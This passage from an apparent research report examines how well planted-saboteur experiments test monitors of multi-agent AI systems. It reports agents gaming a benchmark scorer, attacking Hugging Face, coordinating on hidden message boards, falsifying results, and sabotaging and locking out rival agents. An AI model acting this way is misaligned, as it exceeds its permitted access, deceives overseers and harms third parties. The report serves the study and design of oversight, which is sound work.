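Laws and colleagues ran each puzzle five times and averaged the results. A red team could instead report whether any of its attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the false intermediate result, p is 0.46, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 95%. The same saboteur could have a published success rate of 46% or 95%, depending on the scoring. The 95% figure is probably somewhat too high for a real set of puzzles, because attempts on the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together.

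The average is the right measure if a saboteur gets one chance. The best attempt matters if it can keep trying, but each new attempt also gives the monitor another chance to catch it. In the invented data set, a planted run has a 20% chance of undetected harm, a 65% chance of an alert and a 15% chance that nothing happens and nobody notices. Ten independent attempts would include at least one case of undetected harm 89% of the time. But if the first alert removes the saboteur and it stops after its first undetected success, its chance of ever succeeding undetected cannot exceed

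0.20 / (0.20 + 0.65) = 23.5%

The chance is 20% with one attempt and 23% with two, so further attempts add little. A report that gives the best of many attempts should therefore state whether an alert ends the sequence.

Picking the best of several saboteurs exaggerates the result in another way. Suppose a red team writes ten saboteurs that all have a true success rate of 20%, and tests each in 20 runs. The highest score will average about 34% by luck alone. Choosing a strong saboteur is a reasonable way to test a monitor, but the published success rate should come from new runs done after the choice.

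### What the blue team pays for

If a blue team gets credit for every saboteur it catches and loses nothing for accusing innocent agents, its best strategy is to flag everything. AgentDoG, an existing safety monitor, came close to doing this when Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested it without training it on their attacks. It flagged 91.8% of runs and caught 93.2% of the successful attacks. Its precision was 20.9%, barely above the 20.6% that flagging runs at random would give.

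Scoring by accuracy can favor a monitor that misses nearly all attacks. A small Qwen model that the researchers simply asked to judge each run caught only 1.2% of the successful attacks, yet its accuracy was 75.6%, against 25.9% for AgentDoG. Both were less accurate than a monitor that never raised an alert, which would have been right 79.4% of the time because most runs counted as safe.

A score can avoid both extremes if it sets a price for false accusations. Suppose the blue team earns one point for each planted run it flags and loses k points for each clean run it flags. In the invented data set, the possible scores are:

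| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Flag every run | 100 − 900k |
| Use the monitor | 65 − 45k |
| Never flag a run | 0 |

Using the monitor gives the blue team its highest score only if k is between about 0.04 and 1.44. Below that range, flagging every run scores highest, and above it, switching the monitor off does. The upper limit also depends on the base rate, and would fall to about 0.13 if only 1% of runs had a planted agent.

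The right value of k depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm does little harm if a person spends a minute checking the run, but if the team expels the accused agent, it loses an innocent worker. Suspicion alone can also do harm. In the kitchen experiment, extra vigilance cut honest teams' output from eight soups to five.

Giving a blue team credit for each detection can also be a mistake if the harm continues afterwards. Vaid's reviewer, for example, rejected nearly every cheat but left the code where other agents could copy it. A blue team's score should therefore include the harm that remains after it responds.

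### The minimum a report should state

Percentages can hide both the scoring rule and the amount of data behind it. All of XG-Guard's published AUROCs, for example, are multiples of 1/225, which suggests that each rests on only 225 comparisons between a planted agent and an honest one. Publishing the raw counts lets readers check this and recalculate the result under a different rule. A report should state at least:

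- how many runs the researchers planned, how many they left out and why
- in how many runs the planted agent had an opportunity to act, did act, and caused harm
- how many runs or agents the monitor flagged in each of these groups and in clean runs
- whether the monitor knew that there was a culprit, whether it could answer "nobody", and how many agents it could name
- whether a misled teammate counts as a culprit, a victim or a separate case
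- how many alerts came before the first bad act, between that act and the damage, and after the damage
- the base rate in the experiment, and the precision that the same monitor would have at a lower one
- what the red team's score rewarded, how many saboteurs and attempts it tried, and whether the result is the best or the average
- what a false accusation cost the blue team, and what happened to the accused agent

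## How far a planted agent resembles a real failure

Even a report that states all of this describes only the faults that researchers chose to plant. Whether a team that catches a planted fault would also catch one that arises by itself depends on how alike the two faults are. In a typical planted run, one agent is bad and its teammates are sound. The fault occurs in most of the runs where researchers plant it, because they gave the agent hidden instructions or damaged its output. Unplanned failures often lack one or more of these features.

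### Failures with many culprits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into test software through a specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

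ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

No single agent was the culprit. One opened the main message board, another found working credentials for Hugging Face, and a third gained control of a server there. Zhang and colleagues' rule of blaming the earliest decisive error doesn't clearly identify one either. Correcting the agent that opened the main board might have changed little, because other agents had already been using a different board for about five hours. Erasing the messages didn't stop the agents either. OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July, which wiped an earlier board, but by 8 July agents were writing to one another again.

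Methods built to find one culprit would have worked poorly. An auditor that must name exactly one agent could have found at most 1 of the 700, a recall of 0.14%, and a detector that always flags three could have reached 0.4%. A detector that flags the agent least like the rest might have picked the wrong ones. At the height of the attack, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack, so an agent that refused to take part, as at least one did, would have stood out.

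Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, some only briefly. That is far more than in Vaid's network of 256 agents, where 30% were cheating after one cheat was planted. But the 533 were not a random sample. Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 700 attackers were also at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched. The 90% therefore measures how readily agents that were already misbehaving joined in something worse.

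The incident doesn't provide a detection rate for monitors because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations. That left the other agents as observers. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. In DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, 24 of the 38 agents that learned of the cheating objected to it. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, which weakens their search because about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. They found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

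Nearly all the other agents involved ran on a single OpenAI research model. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which helps explain how so many could go wrong together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a harmless example: 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for their code branch. In a more damaging case, agents that shared a job queue had no way to coordinate, and each repeatedly requested that its own jobs be run. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Correcting any one of those agents would have changed almost nothing. An experiment that corrupts one agent and keeps the rest sound can't reproduce this kind of failure.

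### Several saboteurs working together

Researchers can come closer to such cases by planting several agents that cooperate. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, using teams that discuss a question and then vote. In one condition, each saboteur argued for the wrong answer by itself. In the other, the saboteurs read one another's latest replies, endorsed an ally's argument if it looked strong, and offered a new one if it looked weak.

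The researchers tested three question sets with three models. On average, teams answered 35.7% of questions correctly against independent saboteurs and 30.3% against cooperating ones. The abstract lists this as a relative drop of 5.34%, but that figure matches the difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 15%.

| Team model | Independent saboteurs | Cooperating saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
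| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total difference in damage between cooperating and independent saboteurs. Independent saboteurs had already removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, and on one question set, where they had pushed it below 5%, cooperation did no extra harm. A test with independent saboteurs would have been a fair guide to the damage from cooperating ones for every model here except GPT-5-nano.

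Cooperating agents may also have a goal other than producing a wrong answer. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a task with a known best solution and measured how far each outcome fell short of it, which they call regret, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated hospital, some agents formed a coalition that included the one in control of supplies. When the researchers told the coalition to damage the hospital even at its own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. When they told it to enrich itself, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with no coalition, although the members usually did better than everyone else. Researchers who measured damage only as the gap in overall regret between clean and planted runs would have missed the coalition that enriched itself.

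More saboteurs don't always do more harm. In another task, agents divided up software repairs, and colluders tried to influence the others by claiming authority or trading favours. With some models and topologies this backfired, because the colluders all went for the same attractive job and got in one another's way. In a third task, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague's availability. Belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, but the team's schedule suffered much less.

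### Conflict that looks like sabotage

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents attacked one another even though nobody had planted a saboteur. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared computer and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The agents undid one another's work, soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their hostile code and asked a human to intervene. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs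 ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not always more restrained, since agents running on the stronger Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

All three agents committed sabotage, but none was a saboteur by this report's definition, because none had a hidden harmful objective. A monitor that flagged all three would have 100% precision if the researchers counted hostile acts and 0% if they counted hostile aims. An auditor who was told that exactly one agent was hostile would pick one of the three. Removing that agent would leave the other two fighting, and the person who could fix the problem by changing the instructions would not hear about it.

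A monitor could more easily tell conflicting instructions from sabotage if it could read each agent's assignment as well as its actions. Researchers could test this by mixing three kinds of run: those with a saboteur, those with conflicting instructions, and those with an ordinary accident, such as two agents editing the same file. The monitor would have to identify both the type of problem and the agents involved. Without the last two kinds of run, researchers can't distinguish a monitor that recognizes sabotage from one that assumes malice whenever work goes wrong. The Claude agents made that assumption, which a planted-agent experiment would have counted as a correct detection.

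Anthropic tested whether agents discount false reports and whether they use correct information that only a teammate holds. In the first task, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned about the liar but could identify it by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the second task, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, and only facts held by individual members pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

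The scout task is a planted-fault test, and a model could score better on it by trusting unusual reports less. The same change would make the model do worse on the second task, where the group has to believe a lone member with unusual information.

### Faults that do not arrive on schedule

Researchers who plant a fault know that it will probably occur and roughly when, while someone monitoring a live system may wait weeks without knowing whether there was anything to find.

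*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes such a wait. Wu runs a system of language-model agents that produces regular digests and analyses, and built an automated observer to read them. The observer looks for internal errors that the system has turned into believable text. In one past incident, the system turned error pages into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The observer checks each document against five simple text rules. If a rule flags the document, a language model judges it and must quote its evidence word for word.

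Wu calls the observer "sabotage-validated" after switching off each rule in turn and checking that the past incident it was supposed to catch then slipped through. The test involved no planted saboteur. With all the rules on, the observer caught 6 of 6 known patterns and raised no false alarm on 4 harmless documents, but it caught none of 4 patterns that Wu had kept out of the design. With only four cases, the true recall on new patterns could be as high as about 60%, but the contrast with the known patterns is clear. Any monitor tested on the faults its builders had in mind could likewise do well on those faults and miss new ones.

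Wu then fixed the rules for analysing the results before turning the observer on. It raised no alerts in 12 live days, so Wu reports its precision as undefined, and there was no detection delay to measure.

That silence is weak evidence in either direction. If a fault of the right kind has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each day, 12 days will pass without one about two-thirds of the time, whether or not the observer works. Even if the observer caught every such fault, collecting 20 correct alerts would take about 20 months. Researchers who plant faults could collect as many in an afternoon.

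A planted test can also leave out many real failures. Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 produced no text that the observer could have read, for example because a program had stopped without warning. Even if the observer had read the system's output perfectly, it could have caught at most a third of the incidents.

An unplanned failure may not have a clear divergence point. Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the agents found a way to extract data from its servers and between four and five days after the first message on the main board. But OpenAI researchers said that the company's models had been setting up unauthorised boards since at least May, which would make the delay before the cutoff six weeks or more. In a planted run, the experimenters settle this by deciding what counts as the first bad act.

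### An instructed saboteur and a model with its own aim

Most saboteurs in these experiments follow instructions that researchers wrote. A model that develops a harmful aim by itself might behave differently, and there is little direct evidence on how much.

Using 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel. In one condition, the pair kept their ordinary instructions. In the other, the researchers told them to maximise their own combined reward. The researchers compared both conditions with teams that had only a public channel. They measured whether the pair gained an advantage over their teammates and whether a language model rated the messages as more collusive on a scale from 0 to 5.

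| Compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The judge noticed the instructed pairs with most models, but the uninstructed pairs with hardly any. The researchers take this to mean that uninstructed pairs collude in a way their messages don't reveal, so a monitor tested on instructed saboteurs would look much better than it is. But there may have been little collusion to detect. If the private channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some gain by chance. The chance of 11 or more of the 19 showing a gain would be about a third, and the chance of 15 or more about 1%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to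 talk. In one example from an uninstructed pair, an agent simply suggests that the two avoid choosing the same job.

The Hugging Face attack is a clearer case of misbehaviour without instructions. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not built the main model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not check its work closely. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. The agents began with an ordinary aim, passing the test, and adopted a harmful one after concluding that they couldn't pass honestly. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

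An agent instructed to sabotage has that aim from the start, and the instruction can reveal the agent to a detector, as it did with Mohsin and Rahman's probe. Training a model to sabotage, as Anthropic did for its blind audit, removes the need for an instruction, but the researchers still choose the aim.

These differences don't always make a planted saboteur easier to catch. Researchers often tell saboteurs to be inconspicuous, whereas the OpenAI agents discussed their plans openly on the board, where any monitor reading it could have found them. But about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained results the agents had falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. Even so, planted-agent experiments usually treat the log as accurate, and a monitor that has only seen accurate logs may not cope with a false one.

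### Agents that recognise the test

Teammates may behave better if they suspect a test. Suppose they report 90% of faults when they suspect one and 50% otherwise. If 40% of them suspect a test, the researchers will measure a reporting rate of 66%, although the rate in ordinary work would be 50%. At least one of DeepMind's whistleblowers did suspect a test of its alignment. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure how often their agents recognised the evaluation, but relied on realistic tasks and live interaction, which earlier work had linked to less recognition.

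Knowing about a test can also make behaviour worse. The OpenAI agents knew they were taking a benchmark and had read the paper describing it. From this they wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts, and much of what they did was an attempt to get around that imaginary check. However, the test they recognised was one of hacking skill, not of whether they would report a hostile teammate.

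After each run, researchers could ask agents what they thought the run was for, then compare detection rates between those that suspected a test and those that didn't. Researchers would need to interpret the comparison cautiously, because an agent that noticed something odd may be more likely both to report it and to suspect a test.

### Comparing teams and monitors

The usual reply to these objections is that planted faults are meant for comparing monitors. A planted-agent experiment can show which of two monitors catches the same fault more often, and this ranking may hold for other faults even if the percentages don't. The experiment can't estimate how often agents go wrong in real use, or what share of those failures a monitor would catch.

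The results from Luo and colleagues allow a rough check. They tested five defences against both independent and cooperating saboteurs. One was their own, STAR, which checks each sentence for factual errors, corrects them, and leaves suspicious agents out of the final vote. These are the average shares of questions that the teams answered correctly, over all three models and question sets:

| Defence | Independent saboteurs | Cooperating saboteurs |
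|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% |

The other two defences came fourth and fifth in both conditions, so the ranking of all five stayed the same. Testing only independent saboteurs would have identified the best defence against cooperating ones. But it would have shown G-Safeguard and BlindGuard as equally good, although they differ by 11 points when the saboteurs cooperate. The two attacks are also very similar, since both consist of arguing for a wrong answer.

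When the faults are less similar, even the ranking of teams can change. Hierarchical teams lost the least performance when Huang and colleagues corrupted an agent, but they did far worse than flat teams when Zhou and colleagues damaged messages in transit. The tasks and teams also differed, so the type of fault may not be the only reason. A ranking is more reliable if it holds for several different kinds of fault, such as a persuasive liar, a careless worker, a group that colludes and a pair with conflicting instructions.

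Even an unrealistic planted fault can test whether a monitor's alarm still works. While Wu was developing the observer, its connection to the live alert system failed silently. A disconnected monitor looks the same from the outside as one with nothing to report. An operator can tell the two apart by occasionally planting an obvious fault in a harmless document.
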